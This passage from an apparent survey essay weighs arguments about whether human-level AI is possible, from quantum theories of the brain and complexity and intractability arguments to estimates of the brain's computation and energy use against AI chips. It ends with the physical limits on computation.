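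### Quantum processes in the brain

Penrose reasoned that if mathematicians do something no computer can do, and their brains are physical, then some physical process must be impossible to compute. Ordinary quantum theory doesn't include such a process, because computers can simulate it, so Penrose turned to an unsettled part of the theory. A particle can be in a superposition, a combination of several states at once, yet a measurement always finds it in just one of them. Physicists disagree about whether this "collapse" is a real event and what would cause it. Penrose proposed that gravity causes it, in a way that no program could reproduce.

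Stuart Hameroff, an anaesthetist, suggested that this happens in microtubules, protein tubes about 25 nanometres wide that form part of the skeleton of nerve cells. In the theory Penrose and Hameroff developed in the 1990s, proteins in the microtubules of many neurons enter a shared superposition, and each collapse is a moment of conscious experience that affects what the neurons do next. The superposition would have to last for tens of milliseconds, about as long as the neural events it is supposed to influence.

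Quantum computers need extreme isolation, and many need temperatures near absolute zero, because contact with surrounding particles quickly destroys the useful effects of a superposition, a process called decoherence. In *The importance of quantum decoherence in brain processes* (2000), Max Tegmark calculated that decoherence in a warm, wet brain would take about 10⁻¹³ seconds for a microtubule and 10⁻²⁰ seconds for a neuron in a superposition of firing and not firing. The brain processes in question take at least a thousandth of a second, so even the longer of these times is too short by a factor of ten billion.

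Scott Hagan, Hameroff and Jack Tuszynski replied in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules* (2002) that Tegmark had analysed a different model, with superposed states much further apart than theirs. They calculated a decoherence time of 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds for their own model, and argued that ordered water and a gel around the microtubules could lengthen this about a thousandfold, which would be enough. Luiz Pinguelli Rosa and Jean Faber then reported in *Quantum Models of Mind* (2004) that this criticism of Tegmark was mistaken about the temperature at which the calculation applies. The physicist Henry Stapp accepted the rapid decoherence in *The importance of quantum decoherence in brain processes* (2000), a reply with the same title as Tegmark's paper, and defended a theory in which thoughts influence the brain through quantum effects that survive it.

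All of these times come from calculations. Experiments on microtubules have since found some quantum effects, but much briefer ones. In 2024 Nathan Babcock, Philip Kurian and colleagues reported that molecules of the amino acid tryptophan in microtubules emit ultraviolet light collectively at room temperature, a quantum effect called superradiance that ends within billionths of a second. That same year Michael Wiest's group at Wellesley College gave rats epothilone B, a drug that stabilises microtubules, and then an anaesthetic gas. The treated rats took about 69 seconds longer on average to lose consciousness. Wiest has argued that such results support Penrose and Hameroff. The results suggest that anaesthetics act partly on microtubules, but neurons also use microtubules to transport materials, so there are possible explanations that don't involve quantum effects. Neither experiment measured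 a superposition lasting for milliseconds.

If the brain did use long-lived superpositions, engineers could use them too, since they already build quantum computers. Emulating a quantum brain on ordinary chips might be hopelessly slow, but human-level AI would still be possible. Only Penrose's additional claim, that the collapse is impossible to compute, would mean that no computer could emulate the brain. The evidence for that claim is the Gödel argument, because nobody has a tested theory of how gravity would cause a collapse. Even Penrose accepted, in *Shadows of the Mind*, that people might build a genuinely intelligent device, so long as it wasn't a computer.

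### Complex systems that nobody can model

Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and the philosopher Barry Smith published *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* in 2022. They regard the mind as entirely physical and don't claim that the brain does anything uncomputable. Their claim is that nobody can ever obtain the mathematical description a computer would need. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, restate the argument and answer some of its critics. It runs roughly as follows:

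1. Human intelligence is the behaviour of a complex system, namely a human organism in its natural and social surroundings.
2. Mathematics can describe complex systems only partially, approximately and for limited purposes.
3. A computer can only run algorithms, and an algorithm implements a mathematical model.
4. So no computer can reproduce human intelligence.

A complex system, in the sense used here, constantly exchanges energy with its surroundings, changes its behaviour with the context, and has no fixed set of possible states. It is also non-ergodic, which means that one system's average over time can differ from the average across many such systems at a single moment.

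Landgrebe and Smith illustrate this with a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. In every round, a fair coin multiplies a player's money by either 1.5 or 0.6. The average multiplier is 1.05, so the mean wealth of a large group of players grows by 5% a round. But a win and a loss multiply a player's money by 0.9, so a typical player loses about 5% a round. After a hundred rounds, players who started with £100 have about £13,000 on average, but the typical player has about 50p. The average is so high because a few players are extremely rich.

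Machine learning adjusts a model until its average error on past examples is small. This guarantees good results on new cases only if they come from the same statistical distribution as the examples. Landgrebe and Smith hold that human life never satisfies this condition. A conversation, for instance, creates new contexts and intentions as it goes along.

Landgrebe and Smith are right that the guarantee fails when the distribution changes, but a method can work without a guarantee. People also learn from a past that differs from the future. Landgrebe and Smith accept that the human brain responds well to new situations without preparation, which is how they define intelligence. So at least one physical system copes with a non-ergodic world. A process can also be non-ergodic and still be possible to model, since a few lines of code simulate Peters's gamble exactly. Landgrebe and Smith reply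 that the gamble is too simple to generalise from, because real complex systems lack its recurring patterns. But if the world had no recurring patterns, brains couldn't learn from it either.

William Rapaport, a computer scientist, attacked the second premise in "Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?", a 2024 critique of the book. He argued that Landgrebe and Smith had shown at most that present mathematics cannot produce perfect models of the human mind, not that such models are logically impossible or that no other kind of theory could succeed. He also doubted that human-level AI needs a perfect model.

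That last doubt seems the most damaging. Two people can be equally good doctors without either modeling the other's brain, and a chess program can beat a grandmaster without predicting the grandmaster's moves. Landgrebe and Smith also count all of inanimate nature as complex, yet an autopilot holds its course through turbulence that nobody can predict, because it measures each disturbance and corrects for it. A partial model with feedback is often enough. Their argument doesn't settle whether it is enough for everything people do, which is a question about feasibility.

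In the 2026 essay, Landgrebe and Smith also respond to the claim that a computer could simulate the brain's physics. They argue that such a simulation would need the equations governing about 10²⁶ interacting particles, as well as the particles' starting state, which nobody could measure. They add that even an exact simulation would follow only one possible course of events and so couldn't predict an open world. The difficulty of measuring the starting state is a serious problem for anyone who wants to copy a particular person. But the point about prediction seems mistaken, because a simulated person who took a different course from the original would still be as intelligent.

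Landgrebe and Smith also dispute the experimental evidence. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a well-known programming test, after auditing 138 problems that a strong model kept failing and finding serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Models from several companies could also reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory. When a newer test came out with problems that models were less likely to have seen in training, leading models scored about 23%, while similar models scored over 70% on the older test. The drop was partly due to harder tasks. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that a flawed test can't show that an ability is absent.

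Landgrebe and Smith predict that machines will fail on well-designed tests because they can't cope with sequences of text that weren't in their training material. The new proofs that Fortnow describes count against this, since nobody can have trained a model on the solution to an open problem. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that mathematics has fixed rules and dealing with people doesn't. That distinction is fair, but it means their prediction no longer covers everything new.

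### Learning human behaviour as an intractable problem

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, grant that human thought is a form of computation, so they don't dispute that human-level AI is possible in principle. They argue that it isn't feasible to build by machine learning, and they offer a mathematical proof.

The proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under generous conditions. She can draw as many error-free examples as she likes of situations and how people behave in them, and she may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. Her task, called AI-by-Learning, is to find a program no longer than some limit *K* that picks a human-like behaviour more often than chance would, by a margin of at least 1/*nᵈ*. Here *n* is the number of bits needed to describe a situation and *d* is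 some constant. With two possible behaviours per situation, *n* = 100 and *d* = 2, the program needs to be right only 50.01% of the time. Her method may also fail on some attempts.

To show that this is intractable, van Rooij and colleagues connect it to an artificial puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The puzzle supplies pairs, each consisting of a string of bits and a single-bit answer. It is guaranteed that either some short, efficient program predicts every answer, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The solver has to determine which is true.

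Suppose Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method. Someone could give it the puzzle's pairs, treating the strings as situations and the answers as human behaviour, and then test the resulting program on fresh pairs. If the program did better than chance, a good short program would have to exist. If repeated attempts all failed, there would almost certainly be none. A fast method for AI-by-Learning would therefore also solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly.

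Perfect-vs-Chance probably has no fast method, because it is at least as hard as every problem in a large class called NP. These are the problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, as it can check a completed timetable for clashes. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would yield fast methods for everything in NP. The argument relies on a proof by Hirahara (2022), in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, that learning short programs is NP-hard. The proof uses a translation between problems that involves random choices, so the conclusion depends on the assumption that NP contains problems with no efficient algorithm, even among algorithms that may choose randomly and occasionally be wrong. This assumption is slightly stronger than the conjecture that P doesn't equal NP, which says that some problems with quickly checkable solutions can't be solved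 quickly. Most computer scientists believe both, but nobody has proved either.

#### The reply about arbitrary data

The proof's weak point is its assumption about the data. Guerzhoy (2024) points out in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the reduction works only if Dr Ingenia's method can learn from any distribution of examples that a computer could generate efficiently. But her task was to learn from human behaviour, which is one particular distribution. A method could work well on human behaviour and fail on the puzzle, so the theorem leaves open whether her task is possible.

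The same proof would apply, with only the name of the task changed, to learning to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection that neural networks learned to classify over a decade ago. It would even apply to learning to sort pictures by whether their average brightness is above or below the midpoint. Computers easily learn to do both, so the proof can't show that a particular task is intractable unless it uses some fact about that task.

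Human behaviour has a lot of structure that a learner can use. People's chess moves obey the rules of chess, and the images they respond to contain edges and objects. Learning systems also have inductive biases, or built-in assumptions that suit some kinds of data better than others. The design of the networks that did well on ImageNet effectively assumes that neighbouring pixels are related and that the same pattern can appear anywhere in a picture.

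A defender of the theorem might say that human behaviour includes the hard cases because people can carry out any algorithm, even one that scrambles data beyond recognition. Guerzhoy doubts that people can do this in their heads. They use pen and paper, and learning may be much easier if the data include the intermediate steps. If the data leave out something essential, such as a cipher's secret key, neither a machine nor another person could predict the output. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that human-like behaviour is learnable. A repaired proof of the theorem would need a mathematical description of human behaviour, which nobody has.

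Van Rooij and colleagues draw much stronger conclusions than the theorem supports. They write that existing systems are "decoys" that must be wrong in exponentially many situations, and that anyone who finds such a system very human-like hasn't tested it critically enough. Particular systems may well fail such tests, but researchers would have to run the tests to find out.

#### Evolution and children

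The proof places no restriction on who does the learning, so if it applied to actual human behaviour, it would also apply to children, who learn the language and manners of the people around them from a limited number of examples. Nearly all of them succeed, so luck can't be the explanation. The natural explanation is that evolution has given children suitable inductive biases. But the theorem doesn't rule out engineers giving a machine suitable biases too.

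Evolution didn't solve Dr Ingenia's problem, because it selected creatures for survival, not for matching a sample of human behaviour. Van Rooij and colleagues can therefore accept that evolution produced people and still hold that AI-by-Learning is intractable. But they would then have to accept that engineers could avoid the problem in the same way, by selecting machines for performance rather than resemblance to people. This might still be very difficult, since human intelligence may have evolved only through extraordinary luck, but the theorem isn't evidence for or against that.

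#### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

A result from October 2026 weakens the inference that if a problem is NP-hard, solving it takes an astronomical amount of computation. The result concerns 3-SAT, the best-known NP-hard problem. A 3-SAT problem is a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C", and the task is to determine whether the variables can be set to true or false so that every condition holds. With *n* variables, there are 2ⁿ choices to try. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, under which every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2ᶜⁿ time in the worst case, for some constant *c* greater than zero.

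OpenAI's AI refuted the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) with an algorithm whose running time, ignoring less important factors, is 2 raised to a constant times *n* log log *n*/√(log *n*). As *n* increases, that exponent becomes an ever smaller fraction of *n*, so it eventually falls below *cn* for any positive constant *c*. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) recounts that Anthropic released its own refutation shortly afterwards and that other researchers soon posted simpler proofs. An even more elementary proof had appeared by late November (Cook, *An elementary refutation of ETH*, 2026).

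The new algorithm has no practical use so far. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the version with the best bound tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Fortnow expects that no version will beat the methods that practical 3-SAT programs already use. The speed-up also doesn't carry over to NP problems in general. For example, translating the travelling salesman problem into 3-SAT adds so many variables that the advantage disappears.

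P versus NP is still open, so the assumption behind the theorem of van Rooij and colleagues stands. They write that learning human behaviour in realistic situations would consume "an astronomical amount of resources", but their assumption only implies that the number of steps grows faster than any polynomial. Growth of *n* raised to the power log₂ *n* would satisfy that, and for *n* = 1,000 it comes to about 10³⁰ steps, whereas 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰¹. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was a common reason for expecting numbers closer to the larger figure. Without it, NP-hardness is weaker evidence that a problem takes exponential time, although nobody has a faster algorithm for Perfect-vs-Chance as a result.

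### What each argument would rule out

Even if sound, none of the four arguments would rule out every machine. Lucas argued only about machines that follow fixed rules. He allowed that people might one day build something so complicated that Gödel's theorem no longer applied to it, which he would have called creating a mind. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* presents his argument more broadly, as a case against any machine having the same cognitive abilities as people.

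The Gödel argument and Penrose's theory of collapse would rule out human-level intelligence in digital computers and in the kind of quantum computers engineers now build, but not in an artificial device that used uncomputable physics. Landgrebe and Smith's argument would rule it out in computers of every kind, because people would have no adequate model to program into them, but wouldn't rule out growing a brain from living cells in a laboratory. If Rapaport is right, their argument rules out only programs based on the mathematics people have today.

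The intractability theorem is closest to an argument against present methods. Van Rooij and colleagues intend it to cover all future machine learning, but they proved only that no fast learner can succeed on every distribution of data, given their assumption about NP. That doesn't rule out a learner with the right built-in structure, or an emulation of a brain, which wouldn't have to learn human behaviour from examples.

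## How much computation and energy a human brain uses

Researchers estimate the brain's computation by asking how many FLOP/s a computer would need to do everything the brain does, if it had the right program. They can't measure the brain's FLOP/s directly, as they could a chip's, because the brain doesn't do arithmetic on floating-point numbers. The fullest attempt at an estimate is Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith consulted more than thirty experts, tried four methods, and found 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s plausible. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ is enough, and put the chance that more than 10²¹ is needed at under 10%.

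### Counting synaptic events

Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes. When a spike reaches a synapse, it nudges the voltage of the receiving neuron up or down by an amount that depends on the strength of that synapse. In the simplest model, each arriving spike therefore costs a computer one addition. The count goes like this:

- About 10¹¹ neurons with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each make 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses.
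- Each synapse receives 0.1 to 1 spike a second on average, which makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ events a second.
- At 1 to 100 FLOP per event, the total is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

Many older estimates assumed about 100 spikes a second per neuron, but the brain doesn't have enough energy for that. Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that an average of just 1.8 spikes a second per neuron in the cortex would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses.

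The allowance of 100 FLOP per event is meant to cover what the simplest model leaves out. For example, the current through a synapse rises and fades over some milliseconds, and the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar budgets 40 FLOP for that. Synapses also change strength as a person learns, but the standard learning method in AI only about doubles the computation a network needs. Carlsmith adds nothing for hormone-like signals that drift between cells, because they are slow and reach whole groups of neurons at once. He also adds nothing for the brain's non-neuronal cells, which are about as numerous as neurons but use only around 3% as much energy each.

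The computer must also calculate when each neuron fires. A simple model by Eugene Izhikevich takes 13 FLOP per neuron per millisecond, or about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the whole brain. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, a classic description of the electric currents in a neuron, takes about a hundred times as much. Both totals fall within the range estimated by counting synapses.

Estimates of the brain's computation depend heavily on whether they count operations at a synapse only when a spike arrives. A program that updated every synapse once a millisecond, even without a spike, would need 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s at one operation per update. The level of detail in the model matters even more. In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated that emulating a brain would take from 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, for a model of groups of neurons, to 10⁴³ FLOP/s, for one that tracks single molecules.

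### Comparing brain regions with working programs

Another method is to take a part of the brain whose job a program can already do, and scale up the program's computation to the whole brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec did this in 1988 with the retina, which sends its output to the brain along about a million nerve fibres. He assumed that each fibre carries a signal about edges and movement in one patch of the scene ten times a second. In robot vision, one such detection took about 100 calculations, so he estimated that the retina does the equivalent of 10⁹ calculations a second. The brain is up to 100,000 times as big, which gives about 10¹⁴ calculations a second for the whole brain.

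But the retina does more than Moravec allowed for, such as adapting to changes in light and anticipating where a moving object is going. Researchers have since trained neural networks to predict the spikes of individual retinal cells. Scaling up from those networks gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for a whole retina and 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s for a brain. Carlsmith treats this as weak evidence for a higher figure, because the researchers had not established how small their networks could be, and predicting every spike may take more computation than performing the retina's function.

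Carlsmith made a similar calculation for the visual cortex. EfficientNet-B2, a program that labels photographs about as accurately as people do on a standard test, uses roughly 10⁹ FLOP per image. People can recognise about ten images a second, so matching their speed takes 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. If human-level recognition, which copes with unfamiliar angles and cluttered rooms, takes a hundred times more computation and uses between 0.01% and 0.1% of the brain's capacity, the whole brain comes to 10¹⁵ or 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. Both adjustments are guesses, and other reasonable guesses give anything from 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. It isn't clear that the fraction is even meaningful, since the visual cortex does much besides labelling pictures.

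### Energy limits and communication bandwidth

The energy method divides the brain's power, about 20 W, by the Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. At body temperature, this allows about 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second. An ordinary operation on 8-bit numbers erases at least eight bits, so a computer running on the same power could do at most about 10²¹ such operations a second.

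This isn't a strict ceiling on what a computer would need, because the brain might work in a way that erases few bits but takes many FLOP to imitate. Most of the physicists and computer scientists Carlsmith consulted doubted that it does. The brain's parts are far too wasteful of energy for that. One spike in the cortex uses more than ten billion times the minimum energy needed to erase a bit.

The last method estimates the brain's computation from the rate at which it moves information. The computer scientist Paul Christiano roughly estimated that neurons pass 10¹¹ bytes a second to their neighbours and 10⁹ across longer distances. Nvidia's V100, a 2017 chip that does about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, exceeds both rates. If evolution balanced communication and computation roughly as chip designers do, the brain's computing capacity should be no greater than the V100's.

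AI Impacts, a research group, estimated 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s using a different measure of communication, based on how fast a supercomputer can search a large network. Memory also complicates the comparison with the V100, because at one byte per synapse the brain would hold as much as 3,000 to 30,000 of those chips. Carlsmith had not checked these estimates in detail and put little weight on them.

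### The case for a higher figure

In 2015 Tim Dettmers, a machine-learning researcher, estimated the brain's computation at about 10²¹ FLOP/s, a million times Carlsmith's middle figure. Most of the difference comes from his counting computation inside neurons. A neuron receives its inputs on branching fibres called dendrites, which can produce their own spikes and can respond differently when several inputs arrive close together. If each branch is a small processor, counting one addition per synapse misses most of the computation.

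A 2020 study by David Beniaguev and colleagues seemed to support this. They fed random inputs to a detailed computer model of a single cortical neuron and trained artificial neural networks to predict its output millisecond by millisecond. A good match required a network with seven layers of 128 channels each. When they removed the NMDA receptor currents from the model, a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough. The seven-layer network performs about ten million multiply-and-add steps per millisecond, or 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. Running one such network for each of the brain's 10¹¹ neurons would take 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s.

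Carlsmith found the result interesting but didn't change his range. Beniaguev's team thought a smaller network might do as well. The network was also trained to imitate a model of a neuron, and nobody could fully check that model's accuracy. The difficulty of predicting something also doesn't show how much useful computing it does. Forecasters need a supercomputer to predict a hurricane, for example, even though a hurricane can't do a supercomputer's work. As a better test, the team proposed teaching a real neuron a task that a network of that size can learn, such as recognising handwritten digits.

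Dario Amodei, who advised on the report and later co-founded Anthropic, suggested that dendrites probably add little computation because of their shape. A dendrite branches like a tree, so it can't have more branching points than inputs. For a neuron with 1,000 inputs, adding them all up and deciding whether to fire takes about 1,010 operations. If ten branches each handle 100 of the inputs and apply their own decision step, the total is 1,120, only 11% more.

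The weakness is that this sum counts every input at every moment, whereas the synapse count includes only spikes. At one spike a second per synapse, a neuron with 1,000 synapses receives about one spike per millisecond. If it had 100 branches and the computer had to update each of them every millisecond at 10 FLOP each, the branches would take a thousand times as much computation as the spikes. Whether less frequent updates would be enough is an open question, and probably the most important one for the upper end of the range.

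### The case for a lower figure

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes starts from Carlsmith's synapse count and lowers it. He thinks 10¹⁴ synapses is a much better guess than 10¹⁵, because neurons with thousands of connections are not typical of the whole brain. He also prefers 0.1 spikes per second to 1, and one FLOP per synaptic event to a hundred. This leads him to an estimate of 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

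Byrnes then argues that even this estimate is too high, because it counts the computation needed to imitate neurons rather than to do what they achieve. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly far faster than it can simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator multiplying them. The Super Nintendo games console of 1990 ran at about 3 megahertz. One programmer needed a 3-gigahertz PC, a thousand times as fast, to reproduce it perfectly, yet 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s could already play the same games with small flaws. Byrnes guesses, without giving a calculation, that understanding the brain's methods would reduce the computation needed by a factor of perhaps 100, and he calls 10¹⁴ FLOP/s a very conservative upper bound.

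Carlsmith makes the same point with the V100 chip. Someone who didn't know how it worked might estimate its speed at 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s by counting one operation per transistor per clock tick, which would be 200,000 times too high. Neural activity may also be redundant. In one analysis of brain recordings, about ten variables could describe the activity of several thousand neighbouring neurons.

An RTX 4090, a graphics card for gaming PCs, does 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic. Byrnes therefore gives a 75% chance that one good gaming PC from January 2023 could run an AI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann at human speed, once people had known for a few years how to build such an AI.

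Memory may be the weaker part of his case. He first estimated that an adult brain stores at most 10 gigabytes of useful information. He raised the limit to about 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. This is more than the card's 24 gigabytes, though a PC could store the rest elsewhere. If every synapse's strength mattered, the total would be nearer 100,000 gigabytes. Jacob Cannell, another writer on the subject, has argued that training a human-level AI would take about a thousand such cards just to provide enough memory.

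The most recent estimate, 10¹⁶ FLOP/s with a range of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷, falls between these positions. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) uses it as a benchmark for how much machine thinking the world's energy could support. The low end counts only spikes crossing synapses, while higher values also allow for dendrites and slower chemical signals. Sharma took the range from earlier literature, so it is not independent evidence for the higher figures.

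### Where the brain's 20 watts go

We know much more about how much energy the brain uses than about how much computation it does. Most measurements of its power use fall between 10 and 20 W, about as much as a dim light bulb. Perhaps 40% of that goes to upkeep, such as making proteins, rather than signalling.

In 2021 William Levy and Victoria Calvert estimated how much energy the human cortex uses for computation and how much for communication. They defined computation as a neuron combining its inputs, and communication as sending spikes along fibres and releasing chemicals at synapses. Computation took about 0.1 W and communication about 3.5 W, thirty-five times as much. The remainder of the brain's 20 W goes to regions outside the cortex, to upkeep, and to heat lost when cells turn sugar into a form they can use.

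When comparing the brain's energy efficiency with an AI chip's, it is fairer to divide the brain's FLOP/s by the full 20 W it uses than by the 0.1 W it spends on computation alone. A computation is useless if its result never reaches the next neuron, and AI chips also spend much of their energy moving data.

### One chip against one brain

Nvidia's B200, an AI accelerator from 2024, draws about 1 kW. According to Sharma, its peak in 16-bit arithmetic is about 4 × 10¹² FLOP per joule, or 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at that power. This is a "sparse" rating, which assumes the chip can skip half the multiplications because they involve zeros. Without that assumption, the peak is about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, still twice what Carlsmith thought was probably enough for a brain.

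Chips rarely run at their peak, because they spend time waiting for data, and data centres need power for cooling. Sharma allows for both by using a sustained figure of 10¹² FLOP per joule for AI work in 16-bit or smaller formats. At that rate, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s takes 1 kW, fifty times the power of a brain.

Rubin, the generation that entered volume production in 2026, has a much higher rating of 5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s per accelerator at around 2 kW. That figure is for sparse 4-bit arithmetic, so it isn't directly comparable with the B200's. Four-bit numbers can take only 16 values, while one study found that the strength of a synapse holds at least 4.7 bits of information, or about 26 distinguishable levels. Carlsmith guessed that 8-bit numbers would be precise enough.

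### Thirty years of a brain against one training run

Thirty years is about 9.5 × 10⁸ seconds, so a brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s performs roughly 10²⁴ FLOP by age 30. At 20 W, it uses 1.9 × 10¹⁰ joules over the same period. That is just over 5 MWh, about as much electricity as an average American home uses in six months.

At the same sustained 10¹² FLOP per joule, in 16-bit or smaller formats, a very large AI training run of 10²⁶ operations needs 10¹⁴ joules, or about 28,000 MWh. The run uses a hundred times as much computation as the thirty years of brain activity and more than five thousand times as much energy.

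These ratios depend heavily on the figure for the brain:

| Brain estimate | Brain's FLOP per joule | Power for chips to match it | FLOP in 30 years | A run of 10²⁶ operations is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ FLOP/s | 5 × 10¹¹ | 10 W | 10²² | 10,000 times as much |
| 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 5 × 10¹³ | 1 kW | 10²⁴ | 100 times as much |
| 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 5 × 10¹⁵ | 100 kW | 10²⁶ | About the same |
| 10²¹ FLOP/s | 5 × 10¹⁹ | 1 GW | 10³⁰ | A ten-thousandth as much |

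Sharma concludes that the brain is still far more efficient than silicon, but this conclusion depends on a range of estimates that starts at 10¹⁵. Today's chips already do about twice as much computation per joule as a brain if the correct figure is 10¹³, whereas matching one person would take the output of a large nuclear reactor if Dettmers is right.

The comparison with training is also unequal in other ways. A brain starts with whatever evolution built into it, and its thirty years include everyday use as well as learning. A trained model can be copied, whereas every child has to repeat the learning.

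Byrnes points out that brains and AI divide their computation very differently between learning and working. Turning a newborn into a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times the computation of one year of that engineer's work. Holden Karnofsky, apparently extrapolating from language models, put the same ratio for AI at several hundred million. Carl Shulman has suggested that a human-sized brain would ideally learn for millions of years, but that early humans died far too young for this to evolve. Byrnes suspects that this explains only a small part of the difference and that brains learn by a different method.

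### What matching the brain's figure would prove

If some number of FLOP/s is enough to reproduce everything a brain does, human-level AI needs no more than that and may need much less. For example, multiplying two long numbers in one's head takes an enormous number of spikes, while a chip does it in one operation. Evolution also had to work with slow, noisy cells that grow from a small genome and run on food. Christiano expected the brain's methods to be close to the best possible for at least some tasks. If so, a machine that had to do everything a brain does would save less computation.

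The bound is only as reliable as the estimate behind it. If dendrites do as much computation as Dettmers thought, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s may not be enough to reproduce a brain, in which case it would not be an upper bound.

It also assumes a program as good as the brain's. A worse one could need far more computation. Byrnes's biggest worry about his own low estimate is that researchers might miss some principle that saves the brain many orders of magnitude of computation, and make up for it with brute force.

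A computer with enough processing power still needs the right program. In 2020, Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer that cost about $1 billion, reached 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s in 64-bit arithmetic, four times the top of Carlsmith's range, but nobody could make it do what an ordinary adult does. Similarly, Hodgkin–Huxley models of a roundworm's 300 neurons would take about 4 × 10⁸ FLOP/s, which any phone can manage, but nobody has yet emulated the whole animal.

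Better recordings may not be enough to find the program either. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the usual methods of neuroscience to a simulated 6502, the processor in early Apple computers. They could observe and alter every transistor, which no one can do with neurons. The methods found interesting patterns but did not reveal how the chip processes information.

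## Physical limits on computation, from thermodynamics to present chips

The laws of physics limit how little energy a computer can use, how fast it can run, how much it can store and how quickly its parts can exchange signals. A human brain works within all of these limits on about 20 W, so none of them can rule out human-level AI. They matter for feasibility because they cap how far engineers can improve on today's chips. The remaining room for improvement is enormous, but engineers run into practical obstacles long before they reach the limits.

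### The Landauer limit

In 1949 John von Neumann suggested that every logical operation in a computer must give off a small amount of heat. Reilly and Lloyd (2025), in *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers*, recount how Rolf Landauer of IBM corrected this in the early 1960s by showing that only operations that destroy information have to give off heat.

We can derive the amount by imagining a one-bit memory made from a box that holds a single gas molecule. The bit is 0 when the molecule is in the left half and 1 when it is in the right half. Erasing the bit means setting it to 0, whatever it was before.

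1. Remove the partition between the halves, so that the molecule can be anywhere in the box.
2. Slowly push a piston in from the right until only the left half remains. The molecule keeps hitting the piston, so this takes work.
3. One molecule at temperature *T* in a volume *V* exerts an average pressure of *kT*/*V*, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Adding up the pressure times the change in volume, from *V* down to *V*/2, gives *kT* ln 2 of work. (The natural logarithm of 2 is about 0.693.)
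4. The box stays at the temperature of its surroundings, so the molecule has as much energy at the end as it had at the start. All the work has therefore left the box as heat.

At 300 K, the temperature of a warm room, *kT* ln 2 is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. One joule can therefore erase at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits.

A cleverer mechanism can't avoid this, because the basic laws of motion are reversible, which means that two different states never turn into the same state. If a 0 and a 1 both end up as 0, the difference between them must remain in the jiggling of the surrounding atoms, and that extra disorder is heat.

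Cooling a computer lowers the limit but doesn't reduce the minimum total energy, because even an ideal refrigerator uses as much energy pumping the heat back up to room temperature as the cooling saves. Amir (2026), in *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'*, describes a memory bit made from a tiny whirlpool of superconducting current, which flips using an estimated five times the physical minimum energy. It works at −269 °C, where an ideal refrigerator needs about 70 joules of work to remove one joule of heat and a real one needs several times more. Refrigeration therefore cancels a good part of the device's claimed million-fold advantage over today's chips.

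### Limits on speed, storage and distance

A second limit concerns speed. In 1998 Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved that a system with average energy *E* above its lowest possible level needs a time of at least πħ/(2*E*) to flip a bit, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. It can therefore perform at most 2*Et*/(πħ) operations in a time *t*. The computer has to contain this energy but doesn't use it up. Flipping a bit in a nanosecond requires 1.7 × 10⁻²⁵ joules, far less than the Landauer limit at room temperature, so heat is the tighter constraint at the speeds of present chips.

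Seth Lloyd, a physicist at MIT, calculated in 2000 what this would allow for a computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. By Einstein's *E* = *mc*², a kilogram contains 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, which is enough for 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. Lloyd calculated that the machine could hold about 10³¹ bits. But using all its energy for computation would require turning the kilogram into radiation at hundreds of millions of degrees. Nobody expects to build such a computer, because running it would be like containing a thermonuclear explosion.

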